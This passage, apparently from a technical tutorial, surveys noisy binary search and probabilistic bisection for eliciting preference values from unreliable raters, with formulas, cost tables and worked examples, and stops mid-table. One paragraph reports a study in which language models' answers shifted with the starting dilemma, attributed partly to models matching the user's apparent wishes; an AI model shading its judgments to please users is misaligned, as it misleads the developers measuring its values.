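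Asking about a new midpoint can also expose an earlier mistake. If the search has gone into the wrong half, later answers will keep pointing back towards the boundary it crossed, and a method that tracks all the probabilities can return. Bisection with repetition never goes back, so each step must almost certainly be right. If a developer rounded the capacity limit of 8.4 answers per bit up to nine and asked each question that many times, each majority would be wrong 9.9% of the time, and the whole search would find the right step only 35% of the time.

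Longer searches need more repeats per question, because there are more chances to go wrong. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes the general pattern that if a task takes R error-free queries, repeating each one about log R times is enough to overcome noise. This extra factor is unavoidable for some tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, where a single undetected error makes the result wrong. Search can avoid the factor because answers at different midpoints can be checked against one another.

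The table compares the methods for 1,024 steps. All columns except the minimum allow a 1% chance of failure, and the last column gives the exact binomial count without early stopping.

| Error rate p | Maximum bits per answer | Minimum for 10 bits | Leading terms in Gu and Xu's formula | Burnashev and Zigangirov's upper limit | Majority by repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 19 | 24 | 37 | 90 |
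| 0.2 | 0.278 | 36 | 47 | 67 | 210 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 84 | 111 | 151 | 550 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 344 | 454 | 593 | 2,350 |

A developer who plans with the wrong error rate will collect too few answers or too many. One who assumes p = 0.1 might plan for 24 answers. If the true rate is 0.3, those answers carry at most 2.8 bits, which is too little to identify which eighth of the scale contains θ. A developer who assumes p = 0.4 when the true rate is 0.3 would plan for about four times as many answers as needed.

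The number of answers needed depends much more on the rater's accuracy than on the precision or confidence required. By the formula, at p = 0.3, doubling the number of steps in the scale adds about 8 answers, and cutting the failure probability from 1% to 0.1% adds about 14.

### Fifty years of proofs

The problem of searching with unreliable answers goes back to Alfréd Rényi in 1961 and Stanisław Ulam in 1976. In 1963 the engineer Michael Horstein addressed another form of it with a scheme for sending a message over a noisy line when the sender can see what the receiver got. In effect, the receiver asks at each step whether the message lies above or below the median of the posterior. Burnashev and Zigangirov adapted this to a scale divided into intervals, where the median usually falls inside an interval rather than on an edge. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) explains that their algorithm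 asks about one of that interval's two edges, chosen at random. The algorithm already had the right constant in front of log₂ n, but the paper was in Russian and some later researchers seem not to have known about it.

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) introduced the subject to computer scientists in *Computing with Noisy Information*. They proved that a noisy search over n items needs a number of answers proportional to log n, the same rate of growth as error-free search. Results of this kind don't specify the constant of proportionality, and whether it is 8 or 800 matters to a developer who pays for each answer.

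In 2008 Michael Ben-Or and Avinatan Hassidim rediscovered essentially the same algorithm as Burnashev and Zigangirov and claimed a sharp constant. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, found two flaws in the proof. One was that Ben-Or and Hassidim calculated the expected length of the search by dividing the total information needed by the expected gain per answer. The average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages, so this step needs a separate argument and may add further terms to the bound.

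The more serious flaw was that the proof assumed independence without justification. It sorted the queries by position, took those in some stretch of the scale and treated the number of correct answers among them as binomial. In an adaptive search, however, earlier answers decide where later queries go. Suppose that θ is 0.6 and the search keeps asking at 0.7 until the rater picks the softer reply, which is correct, then moves on. Every batch of answers at 0.7 now ends with a correct one, so the number of correct answers in a batch cannot be binomial. A developer who estimates error rates from the records of an adaptive search can make the same mistake. With a true error rate of 30%, the average share of errors in such batches would be only about 17%.

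Dereniowski and colleagues gave new algorithms with corrected proofs. For any θ, the number of answers needed is log₂ n / I(p) plus terms that grow more slowly with n, with unspecified constants. They also cover searches that start with prior knowledge, where the entropy of the prior replaces log₂ n in the leading term. If earlier research has reduced the uncertainty about θ from 10 bits to 7, the leading term at p = 0.3 falls from 84 answers to 59. Gu and Xu then reduced the confidence term, making it half the size of Burnashev and Zigangirov's for raters only slightly better than chance.

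### Answers that approach chance near the target

All these counts assume that the rater is as reliable close to θ as far from it. That is false under the logistic model with slope 10. If θ lies in the middle of its step, the nearest midpoints are 1/2,048 away, and the rater gives the expected answer there only 50.1% of the time. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 at just one edge would take nearly 390,000 answers, so finding the exact step is the wrong goal.

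Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, replaced it with a less strict one. They consider a row of coins whose probability of landing heads increases along the row, and look for the place where this probability crosses a target τ. Here, each midpoint on the bluntness scale is a coin, and heads means that the rater picks the softer reply. This becomes more likely as the midpoint rises, and its probability crosses the target, one half, at θ. A position is good enough if its probability of heads is within a tolerance ε of the target. With slope 10 and ε = 0.1, this includes every midpoint within 0.04 of θ, or about 83 of the 1,024 steps.

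The model only requires the probabilities to rise along the scale, so a developer needn't know whether the curve is logistic or normal. The model doesn't correct for a default, though, so the search finds the shifted point. Gretta and Price mention a use in toxicology, finding the dose that kills half of a population. The same search finds a population's median if every query goes to a new randomly chosen patient, because the probability of heads is then the share of patients who prefer the softer reply.

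The distinction between exact and uncertain answers also comes up when developers ask people to approve a system. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a developer who sends some conversations to a cautious chatbot, which gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts, and the rest to a permissive one, which does so for 0.9%. A safety team with a limit of 0.5% would accept any mixture that sends at least half of the conversations to the cautious chatbot. The developer can find that threshold by proposing mixtures and asking the team to accept or reject each one. Teh and Goldberg assume exact answers, which they consider most appropriate for automated tests with a fixed pass mark, and extend their main results to independent random errors. They acknowledge that human reviewers may be unsure near their thresholds, the case that Karp and Kleinberg's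 model describes.

Karp and Kleinberg gave two algorithms that need on the order of (log n)/ε² answers for a fixed level of confidence. No algorithm can improve on this growth rate, but Gretta and Price found that the constants are very large. The table gives their comparison for τ = 0.5, ignoring lower-order terms. L is ln n/(2ε²), which is about 347 for 1,024 steps and ε = 0.1.

| Method | Proven number of answers | Estimated constant after tuning |
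|---|---|---|
| Bisection with repetition | L × ln(log₂ n / δ) | not given |
| Karp and Kleinberg, gradual reweighting | 4,000 L × ln(1/δ) | about 31 |
| Karp and Kleinberg, backtracking | 476,909 L × ln(1/δ) | about 2,000 |
| Gretta and Price | L | not given |

By this estimate, the better of Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms beats plain repetition only when n exceeds 2^(e^31). That number has almost nine trillion digits, so no real scale will be that long.

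Gretta and Price's own algorithm comes close to the capacity limit. The proofs for a constant error rate work because the probability of the correct step grows with every answer until it dominates. When many midpoints are close to chance, no single step may ever dominate, and the search wanders among positions that are all good enough. Gretta and Price prove that a search of about the capacity length must spend a certain share of its queries at such positions. Their algorithm therefore takes a few evenly spaced entries from the list of positions it visited, at least one of which is very likely to be good enough, and uses a short second search to pick among them. With success probability 1 − δ, the total number of answers is at most

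(1/C) × (log₂ n + O((log n)^(2/3) (log 1/δ)^(1/3) + log 1/δ)),

where C is the capacity, equal to I(0.5 − ε) when τ is 0.5, and O(...) stands for terms with an unspecified constant. Other targets cost less. Finding the midpoint at which three quarters of patients would choose the softer reply takes about 25% fewer answers than finding the median, because the leading term is proportional to τ(1 − τ).

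The simulation results are weaker for a scale as short as the bluntness scale. Gretta and Price set ε to 0.1, allowed a 15% chance of failure and tested four arrangements of coins, including one with a stretch of near-chance coins around the target. Their algorithm needed fewer answers than repetition once n was above about 1,000, and 2.3 times fewer for a billion positions. At n = 1,000, backtracking needed more than 2.9 million answers in the simplest arrangement, while the other methods needed fewer than 6,000. By an exact binomial count, repetition takes about 1,100 answers under these conditions. If the new algorithm and repetition need about the same number of answers near n = 1,000, the new algorithm also needs about three times L there. Gretta and Price report that 28% of the answers went to a stage that the theory counts as a lower-order term. Repetition is a reasonable choice for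 1,024 steps and a rater whose error curve is unknown.

A developer who knows more about the rater can use fewer answers. The algorithm treats every midpoint outside the tolerance as if the rater were right only 60% of the time, but a logistic rater with slope 10 is right 88% of the time at a distance of 0.2. Gretta and Price list exploiting such easy questions as future work. The method in "Running the search along one dimension" exploits them by updating the posterior with a fitted error model.

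### What a fixed list costs

So far, every search has chosen its midpoints in the light of earlier answers. If a developer has to fix all of them in advance, Zhu and colleagues prove that after T answers there is always some θ for which the probability of failure is at least

¼ e^(−TD/n), where D = (1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p).

For 1,024 steps, p = 0.3 and a failure probability of 1%, a fixed list of questions requires at least about 9,700 answers, while an adaptive search requires at most 151 on average. At ten dollars an answer, the fixed list costs at least about $97,000 and the adaptive search costs at most about $1,500 on average.

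Two neighbouring steps differ only in the answer to the question whose midpoint lies between them. Answers at the other 1,022 midpoints are equally likely whichever of the two steps contains θ, so they cannot help to tell the steps apart. A fixed list therefore needs nine or ten answers at every midpoint, because any midpoint might be the one that matters. An adaptive search finds the right neighbourhood first and then concentrates its answers there.

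The difference is much smaller on a coarser scale. With 32 steps and the same error rate, a fixed list needs at least about 300 answers, and an adaptive search needs at most about 108 on average. Annotation companies often deliver answers in batches, and adapting only between batches still avoids many of the extra questions. Without errors, a first batch of 31 questions at evenly spaced midpoints narrows 1,024 steps to 32, and a second batch of 31 finds the right one. Two batches therefore need 62 questions, while a single batch needs 1,023.

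The penalty also depends on the error model. Under the logistic model, answers at many midpoints provide some information about θ, because the rater's probabilities change gradually along the scale. One answer provides k²P(1 − P) units of information, where P is the probability of the blunter reply, and the standard error in a large sample is one over the square root of the total information. With slope k = 10, an answer at the indifference point provides 25 units, while answers at evenly spread midpoints provide about 9.8 on average when θ is 0.6. To estimate θ with a standard error of 0.02, a developer would need about 100 answers at the indifference point, or about 255 from a fixed list of evenly spread midpoints. The ratio is roughly k/4, so adaptive choice saves the largest share of answers when raters can tell small differences apart.

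## Running the search along one dimension

Probabilistic bisection, which grew out of Horstein's scheme for communicating over noisy lines, chooses a new midpoint after every answer and never discards any part of the scale. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) sets out the procedure for a known error rate p. For the bluntness scale, it works as follows.

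1. Choose a prior, such as a uniform density from 0 to 1.
2. Find the median of the posterior, the point with half the probability on each side, and show the rater two replies with that midpoint.
3. If the rater picks the blunter reply, multiply the density above the midpoint by 2(1 − p) and the density below it by 2p. If the rater picks the softer reply, swap the two factors.
4. Go back to step 2. When the answers run out, or the posterior is narrow enough, report the median and an interval.

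The factors in step 3 come from Bayes' rule. Each side holds half the probability before the update, so the new total is (1 − p) + p = 1 and needs no further adjustment.

### A worked search

In this example, p = 0.3, so the factors are 1.4 and 0.6, and the true θ is 0.62. The first midpoint is 0.5, and the rater picks the blunter reply. The upper half of the scale now holds 70% of the probability and the lower half 30%, so the new median is the point above 0.5 that adds another 20%. At a density of 1.4, that point is 0.143 higher, at 0.643. The rater then picks the softer reply. This raises the density between 0.5 and 0.643 to 1.96 and leaves it at 0.84 everywhere else, so the median drops to 0.541. The table shows the later steps of the search, and its last column gives the range that holds the middle half of the posterior.

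| Query | Midpoint | Choice | Correct? | New median | Middle half of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | blunter | yes | 0.643 | 0.417 to 0.821 |
| 2 | 0.643 | softer | yes | 0.541 | 0.298 to 0.702 |
| 3 | 0.541 | softer | no | 0.425 | 0.213 to 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.425 | blunter | yes | 0.520 | 0.354 to 0.646 |
| 5 | 0.520 | blunter | yes | 0.579 | 0.496 to 0.747 |
| 6 | 0.579 | blunter | yes | 0.641 | 0.543 to 0.819 |
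| 7 | 0.641 | softer | yes | 0.597 | 0.519 to 0.699 |
| 8 | 0.597 | blunter | yes | 0.628 | 0.577 to 0.785 |
| 9 | 0.628 | softer | yes | 0.606 | 0.530 to 0.642 |
| 10 | 0.606 | blunter | yes | 0.622 | 0.596 to 0.744 |

The third answer is wrong. Plain halving would have permanently discarded everything above 0.541, including θ. Here the probability that θ is above 0.541 only fell from 50% to 30%, and the next two answers raised it to 42% and then 59%.

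The final median of 0.622 makes the search look more accurate than it usually would, because this rater made only one mistake in ten answers, when three would be typical. Even so, the posterior is still very wide, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.95. The ten answers reduced the entropy by about 1.2 bits, and finding one step in 1,024 takes ten bits. A developer who reported the median without the interval would be claiming far more precision than the answers support.

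### Why the median is the best question

Suppose the posterior puts probability u above a question's midpoint. The rater then picks the blunter reply with probability u(1 − p) + (1 − u)p. The information gain is the entropy of that answer minus H(p), the entropy due to the rater's own errors. When p is the same everywhere, H(p) is too, so the best midpoint is the one that makes the two answers equally likely. This is the posterior median, where u = 0.5. With p = 0.3, a question at the median gains 0.119 bits, and one at the upper quartile (u = 0.25) gains 0.090.

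Here, choosing the best question at each step is also the best plan for the whole series, which is not always the case. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) shows that with a fixed pattern of errors, the best available question reduces expected entropy by the same amount whatever the earlier answers were, so asking a worse question now can't set up a better one later. According to *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013), Jedynak and colleagues proved that bisection at the median minimises expected entropy. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small error, since a posterior can be narrow and misplaced. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson later proved that the expected error also shrinks geometrically, as it does in error-free halving, though more slowly, according to *Convergence Analysis of the Random Bisection Method* (2026).

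The method has had some use with human annotators. *Detecting Statements in Text* (2024) used it to set the threshold at which a classifier should decide that a text makes a given claim, with an assumed error rate of 0.3. The paper also tested assumed rates of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which were expected to change the speed of the search but not the threshold it reached. At every setting, the threshold came closest to the best value, on average, after about 30 annotations. At 0.3 and 0.4 it then stopped improving. According to the paper, noise is especially likely close to the threshold, which is where this search places most of its questions.

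### Near the target

As the median approaches θ, a logistic rater's accuracy falls towards 50%, so a search that assumes p = 0.3 throughout gives each answer too much weight. For example, a rater with slope 10 is right 55% of the time at a distance of 0.02 from θ. After a hundred such answers, there is about a 7% chance that the wrong side leads by six votes or more, and the search treats a lead of six as odds of 161 to 1 in that side's favor. The posterior can then become very narrow around the wrong point.

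Using the correct error rate at each midpoint fixes the overconfidence but can make the search repeat the least useful question. If the rater is right only half the time at the median, then H(p) is one bit, and the answer gives no information about which side of the median θ is on.

*Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions* (2025) partly protects the search from mistaken answers by having the two halves of each split share a strip around the midpoint. A mistaken answer then doesn't rule out θ if θ lies within the strip. On the bluntness scale, if the rater first chooses the blunter reply, the search might rule out only values below 0.4. It then keeps 60% of the range after each answer instead of 50%, and needs 14 answers instead of ten to narrow the range a thousandfold. But the strip narrows with the range, so after a few rounds θ can again fall just outside it. The paper analyses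 sensor readings, whose errors may not resemble those of people judging replies.

### Repeating a question until one side clearly leads

Frazier and colleagues keep the median and repeat each question until the answer is reliable. After m answers to the same question, they compare the lead of one reply over the other with a boundary

k_m = √(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ)),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. They stop when the lead reaches the boundary. This is a "test of power one", which means that it eventually reaches a verdict with certainty unless the rater is exactly indifferent. The verdict is wrong with probability at most γ/2, however unreliable the single answers were. The developer then reweights the two sides once, using any assumed accuracy between 50% and 1 − γ/2.

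The developer doesn't need to know the error rate, but the test needs more answers when it is unknown. With γ = 0.1, the test can stop after ten answers at the earliest, and only if they are unanimous. Stopping after 100 answers requires a split of at least 69 to 31, and stopping after 1,000 requires at least 568 to 432. The test would typically stop after about 84 answers from a rater who is right 70% of the time, and after about 2,000 from one who is right 55% of the time.

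Frazier and colleagues prove that the distance between the median and θ shrinks exponentially with the number of midpoints tested. The error also shrinks exponentially with the total number of answers, T, if accuracy stays above some fixed level greater than 50% right up to θ. If accuracy instead falls steadily to 50% at θ, as in the logistic model, the tests get longer as the midpoints approach θ. A weighted average of the midpoints, with more weight on those where the test ran longest, has an error of order T^(−1/2+ε) for any ε > 0. The final median alone does slightly worse than T^(−1/2). Halving the error takes four times as many answers at the square-root rate, but only a fixed number of extra answers at the exponential rate.

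The proofs assume that repeated answers are independent. If the same error persisted across repetitions, the wrong answer would build a decisive lead. It is safer to use a different pair of replies for each repetition, keeping only their midpoint the same.

### Refining a trained model with comparisons

*A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (Cao and Bayati, 2024) applies this test to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Noisy labels can produce a model that contradicts common sense. In the paper's pricing example, the model estimates that demand rises with price, when it should fall. Cao and Bayati first use lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, to select the few features that matter. People then compare versions of the model, and probabilistic bisection uses their answers to refine the remaining coefficients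 one at a time.

For each query, Cao and Bayati place the two options at equal distances on either side of the median. The gap between the options affects how accurately people choose, so the developer has to tune it. Cao and Bayati also cap the number of times each query is repeated. Near the target, a long, undecided test is a sign that the median is close enough, so the search can stop there. Two equally bad options can also produce such a test, so the cap applies only after the search has made enough moves to probably be near the target.

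If accuracy stays above a fixed level greater than 50%, the number of answers needed to reach precision ε with failure probability δ is proportional to log(1/(δε)). Otherwise the number grows roughly as ε^(−2κ), where κ describes how fast the difference in value between the options vanishes near the target. The logistic model has κ = 1, so halving ε quadruples the number of answers, whereas if κ were 1/2, the number would only double.

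People can't meaningfully compare two coefficients, so Cao and Bayati also give a method for choosing data points on which the two versions of the model make different predictions. They report that, in experiments with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, comparisons helped most when the labels were noisy, the comparisons were accurate and there were few features. The task was stylised, and it is unclear how far this result carries over to values. Their model includes human bias only as a constant added to the appeal of both options. This constant cancels out in a comparison, so the model leaves out biases that would not cancel, such as a preference for the softer option.

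### Estimating the error rate and asking away from the median

Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017), in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, object that the power-one test uses too many of a limited number of questions at one point. They instead ask a fixed number of questions, K, at each midpoint, estimate the rater's accuracy there from the size of the majority, and use that estimate to reweight the two sides.

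The estimate is too high near θ because even random answers produce a majority. If a rater answers at random, the larger side has on average 62% of ten answers and 52.5% of 250. In either case, a typical batch produces odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of a side that won by chance. Small batches do more harm because the same budget is split into more of them, and each one adds another false signal. In the simulations, batches of 50 did no better than choosing midpoints at random from the whole scale.

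Rodriguez and Ludkovski also move the questions away from the median. Suppose the posterior is uniform within 0.1 of θ and the rater has slope 10. A question at the median gives no information about which side θ is on, because the rater is right only half the time there, while a question at either quartile gives about 0.033 bits. They tried alternating between the quartiles, drawing each midpoint at random from the posterior, or comparing the estimated information gain at two candidate points.

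Their simplest experiment matches Thurstone's model from "Choosing a model of rater error" with s = 0.2, so its rater is close to the one in these examples. Each search used 20,000 answers, far more than most developers would buy to locate one value. The average error was 0.0024 with random midpoints, batches of 500 and accuracy estimated from the majority. The power-one test had an error roughly three to five times as large and got through only six or nine midpoints before the answers ran out.

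The reported intervals were much worse than the estimates. In the best of these runs by average error, the 95% intervals contained θ only about 20% to 30% of the time. Among methods that used only the direction of each answer, the best coverage was 72%, and those intervals came with a larger error. Rodriguez and Ludkovski leave open whether any version of their approach is certain to converge to θ, so it has no proven rate to compare with that of Frazier and colleagues. A developer who uses such a method should trust the median more than the interval around it.

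In their second paper, *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (2018), Rodriguez and Ludkovski pool information between midpoints by fitting a smooth curve to all the answers so far. They assume that a rater who is right 60% of the time at one midpoint will be right about as often at a nearby one. The curve also predicts accuracy at midpoints with no answers yet, which helps to choose the next question and how many times to repeat it. In three synthetic tests, errors fell faster than with separate estimates for each midpoint, and the intervals contained the true value much more often.

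### Using the whole error curve

All these methods multiply the probability density at every value of θ on one side of the midpoint by the same factor. They assume very little about the rater, but they discard some information. Suppose ten answers at a midpoint of 0.6 split five to five. This is strong evidence that θ is close to 0.6, though it doesn't show whether θ is above or below it. A logistic rater with slope 10 is about 75 times as likely to produce that split when θ is 0.6 as when θ is 0.8.

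A developer with a fitted error model can use this evidence by multiplying the density at each possible θ by the probability that a rater with that θ would have given the answer. If the rater chooses the blunter reply at 0.5, the factors (scaled so that 1 means no change) are 1.96 at θ = 0.9, 1.10 at 0.52, 0.90 at 0.48 and 0.04 at 0.1. With a uniform prior, the median moves to 0.742, compared with 0.643 in the worked search, because a rater with this slope rarely errs when θ is far from 0.5.

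This changes the advice about the median. For the posterior that is uniform within 0.1 of θ, the full update gains 0.056 bits from a question at the median and 0.053 from one at a quartile. Although close calls give little information about which side of the question θ is on, they help show how far away it is, and the full update uses both kinds of information. This probably explains an odd result in Rodriguez and Ludkovski's first paper. When they supplied the true accuracy at every midpoint and always asked at the median, the estimates were excellent but the intervals stayed very wide.

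The square-root rate remains, because each answer from a rater with slope 10 provides at most 25 units of information about θ, but the constant improves. For the simulated rater with s = 0.2, a method that knew the whole curve could in principle reach an average error of about 0.0014 with 20,000 answers, compared with the 0.0024 above.

The advantage disappears if the curve is wrong. A developer who doesn't know the slope can keep a joint posterior over θ and the slope, and ask some questions well away from the median, where the slope visibly affects the answers. For a single value and a few hundred answers, this seems the best default if test questions support the fitted curve. Otherwise, repeating questions is safer, since it only requires a rater who is right more often than wrong on each side of θ. Neither method corrects a shared bias, so a narrow posterior is not enough reason to stop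 when raters might share one ("Detecting shared bias and deciding when to stop").

### Finding a welfare function with ten questions

Bluntness is an easy value to put on a line. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, search along a more abstract one, which describes how someone weighs harms to different groups. Suppose an outcome causes harm s_g to group g, and the groups have known weights w_g that sum to 1. The total harm is a power mean:

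M_θ = (Σ w_g s_g^θ)^(1/θ), with θ ≥ 1.

At θ = 1 this is the weighted average, the utilitarian measure. As θ grows, the worst-off group counts for more, and at θ = ∞, the egalitarian extreme, only the largest harm matters. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) explains that when the family is used for benefits instead, the egalitarian extreme is at minus infinity, where only the smallest benefit matters. It also cites axioms by Cousins under which these power means are the only possible welfare functions.

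A comparison of two outcomes tests whether θ is above or below some value. For example, one outcome might harm each of two equally weighted groups by 5, while another harms only the second group, by 9. A utilitarian prefers the second outcome because its average harm is lower, at 4.5, and an egalitarian prefers the first. The preference switches at θ = 1.18, which is the midpoint this pair tests. Reducing the 9 to 7.07 moves the midpoint to 2, and reducing it to 5.36 moves it to 10.

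Large exponents lead to almost the same choices, so Becquey and colleagues measure precision by the largest difference between the harms that two exponents assign to the same outcome, with harms scaled from 0 to 1. For two equal groups, this difference is 0.207 between exponents of 1 and 2, and 0.033 between exponents of 10 and 20. A search that repeatedly halves this difference, instead of the gap between exponents, needs a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the precision. For two equal groups and an exponent anywhere from 1 to infinity, their bounds imply at most 12 queries at a tolerance of 0.0001.

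The experiments used four language models, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, none newer than April 2025. Each model was given dilemmas such as how to distribute disaster relief, in 100 searches starting from θ = 1 and 100 starting from infinity. The group weights varied between runs. On average, the searches reached the tolerance within ten queries, and none needed more than 25.

However, the answer depended on the starting point. In the disaster scenario, all four models were roughly utilitarian when the search began at θ = 1 and tended to be more egalitarian when it began at infinity. Becquey and colleagues suspect that the first dilemmas anchor a model's later answers, perhaps because models tend to give answers that match the user's apparent wishes. They suggest mixing in random dilemmas to weaken this effect. In the same scenario, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 were more utilitarian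 than Llama 4.

The search's query bounds assume that every choice fits a single θ, so one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true value. Probabilistic bisection would handle independent errors but need more queries. It would not remove the dependence on the starting point, because an anchored model repeatedly errs in the same direction. The researchers also set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating a question would have revealed little. Starting from both ends did reveal the dependence, and for a developer using an AI judge, this check takes only a second search of about ten queries.

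## Choosing comparisons when the value has several dimensions

Patients differ in more than how bluntly they want to hear bad news. Suppose that a second number describes how much detail they want, from 0 (only the diagnosis) to 1 (every statistic), so that θ is a point (θ1, θ2) in a square. A rater compares a soft, brief reply at (0.2, 0.3) with a blunter, fuller one at (0.6, 0.5). Under the ideal point model the rater picks the nearer reply, and comparing the squared distances shows that this is the first one when

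2θ1 + θ2 < 1.2.

The boundary is a line through the midpoint of the pair, (0.4, 0.4), at right angles to the line joining the two replies. With three values the boundary is a plane, and with more than three it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions.

A single answer now depends on both values. A rater at (0.3, 0.9) wants bad news softened, but picks the blunter reply because it comes closer to the amount of detail they want. To learn about bluntness alone, the developer has to show two equally detailed replies.

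In other models θ is a list of weights. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) gives each user a weight for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and scores a reply by the weighted sum of its ratings on the three. If z lists the differences between two replies' ratings, the user tends to prefer the first reply when θ · z, the weighted sum of those differences, is above zero. The boundary, where θ · z is zero, is also a plane in the space of possible θ, but it always passes through the origin. With positive weights, more of a quality is always better. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) points out that an ideal point allows for too much as well as too little. A reply can be too blunt or not blunt enough, so bluntness needs an ideal point, but a weight probably suits helpfulness.

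### When no available pair halves the candidates

On the bluntness scale, some midpoint always halves the remaining probability, and the developer only needs one reply on each side of it. With several values, the available pairs may not include one that halves the probability. Suppose that θ has eight equally likely positions, evenly spaced around a circle, and that every available pair separates one position from the other seven. The developer then has to test positions one at a time, which takes up to seven questions and 4.4 on average. A pair whose boundary ran through the centre would separate four positions from four, and three well-placed boundaries of this kind would find θ. With 1,024 positions, testing one at a time takes up to 1,023 questions, while halving takes ten.

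In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, Nowak (2009) studies generalized binary search, the obvious way to choose questions from a limited pool. At each step, it picks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, then discards the candidates that the answer contradicts. It looks only one step ahead. Finding the best complete plan is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

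Nowak proves that the greedy search works well under two conditions. One is that the pool is balanced, which the coherence parameter c* measures. Suppose we draw questions at random and record how often a rater at each candidate position would say yes. Each candidate then has a gap between its share of yes answers and its share of no answers. We choose the probabilities of drawing each question to make the largest gap as small as possible, and c* is the size of that gap. It is 0 if some choice of probabilities makes every candidate's answers split evenly, and close to 1 if, under every choice, some candidate almost always gives the same answer.

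The other condition is that the pool is k-neighbourly. This means that a chain of available questions connects any question to any other, and that each step along the chain changes the correct answer for at most k candidates. If most candidates imply yes at one end of the chain and no at the other, the count has to pass close to half somewhere in between, and the question at that point makes a good cut. With N candidates, the search then takes at most

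log N / log(1/λ), rounded up, where λ = max{(1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2)}.

On the bluntness scale, moving the midpoint by one step changes the answer for one position, so k = 1. If we include a midpoint beyond each end of the scale, c* = 0. The bound for 1,024 positions is then 18 questions, while halving needs ten. Nowak says the constant in the bound may not be the best possible. For the eight positions on the circle, c* is 0.75. For 1,024 positions on a circle, c* is 0.998 and the bound is about 7,100 questions, which is worse than testing every position in turn. A developer in this situation should write new replies that produce a central cut.

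When answers contain independent errors, Nowak's search reweights candidates instead of discarding them, much as probabilistic bisection does (see "Running the search along one dimension"). Under the same two conditions, the number of answers it needs still grows only with log N.

### Ranking items and locating a person

A pool of replies with known positions also limits which rankings are possible. Jamieson and Nowak count them with a recursion. If Q(n, d) is the number of rankings of n items that some θ in d dimensions can produce, then

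Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) Q(n − 1, d − 1).

The 32 replies in the first section had 497 possible rankings in one dimension. In two dimensions they have 118,297, so at least 17 questions are needed instead of nine. Without any map of the replies, there would be about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible rankings, and at least 118 questions would be needed.

Their procedure takes the items in random order and pairs each new item with those already ranked. If the boundary for a pair misses the region where θ can still be, earlier answers already determine the outcome, so the procedure skips the question. Once k items are in place, the chance that a given pair still needs asking is roughly proportional to d/k². The next item has k such pairs, so it needs about d/k questions, and adding these up over all n items gives a total proportional to d log n. The procedure achieves this by skipping redundant questions,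 without searching for the best one to ask.

Random selection cannot skip them, so by Jamieson and Nowak's bound it needs at least 351 of the 496 pairs for even a 50% chance of identifying the ranking of 32 items in two dimensions. In their error-free simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the adaptive procedure never used more than twice the theoretical minimum. These results are for typical arrangements. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of n items require at least n − 1 questions, for the same reason as the circle.

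A developer often wants the position of θ, not a ranking. Massimino and Davenport prove that if the items are drawn at random, the number of comparisons needed to locate θ within a distance ε is proportional to d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and that no fixed set of comparisons can guarantee the same accuracy with many fewer. Random comparisons need this many because the chance that a random boundary separates two nearby points is proportional to the distance between them. When the remaining region is a tenth as wide, only about a tenth as many random questions can narrow it further. The spread of the items also matters. If they are bunched together, every boundary passes close to the centre and we can't tell from the answers how far out θ lies. If they are too widely scattered, many boundaries miss the region where θ might lie.

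Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, give a limit for adaptive methods. If θ is equally likely to lie anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1, then after i answers the mean squared error is at least

d × 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe).

At this best possible rate, the typical error halves with every d answers. In four dimensions, reducing the error tenfold would take about 13 more answers, whereas a fixed random list would need roughly ten times as many. Real raters make errors, so no method will reach this rate with them.

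Asking the same person to compare items i and j again doesn't fix persistent errors. Jamieson and Nowak instead ask the person to compare i with k and k with j, for several items k that may lie between them. If both answers put the items in the order i, k, j, they count as a vote for i over j. This works only when enough other items lie between i and j, so the procedure skips any item it can't place reliably.

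### Information gain with several values

A cut that divides the candidates evenly is only useful if the rater's answer depends on which side θ is on. Information gain takes this into account. The total uncertainty about θ and the answer Y together is the same whichever we learn first, so

H(θ) + H(Y | θ) = H(Y) + H(θ | Y),

where H(Y | θ) is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain, on average, if we knew θ. Rearranging gives

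H(θ) − H(θ | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | θ).

The left-hand side is the expected fall in uncertainty about θ. The right-hand side is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the expected entropy of the answer given θ. It is much easier to calculate because an answer has only two possible values, while θ may have many dimensions.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be (0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.7), (0.7, 0.3) or (0.7, 0.7). A rater picks the wrong reply 10% of the time when one is closer to θ, and chooses at random when both are equally close. The table compares three pairs of replies.

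| Replies | Chance of the first reply, by candidate | Predicted answer | Expected entropy given θ | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position, different greeting | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50–50 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
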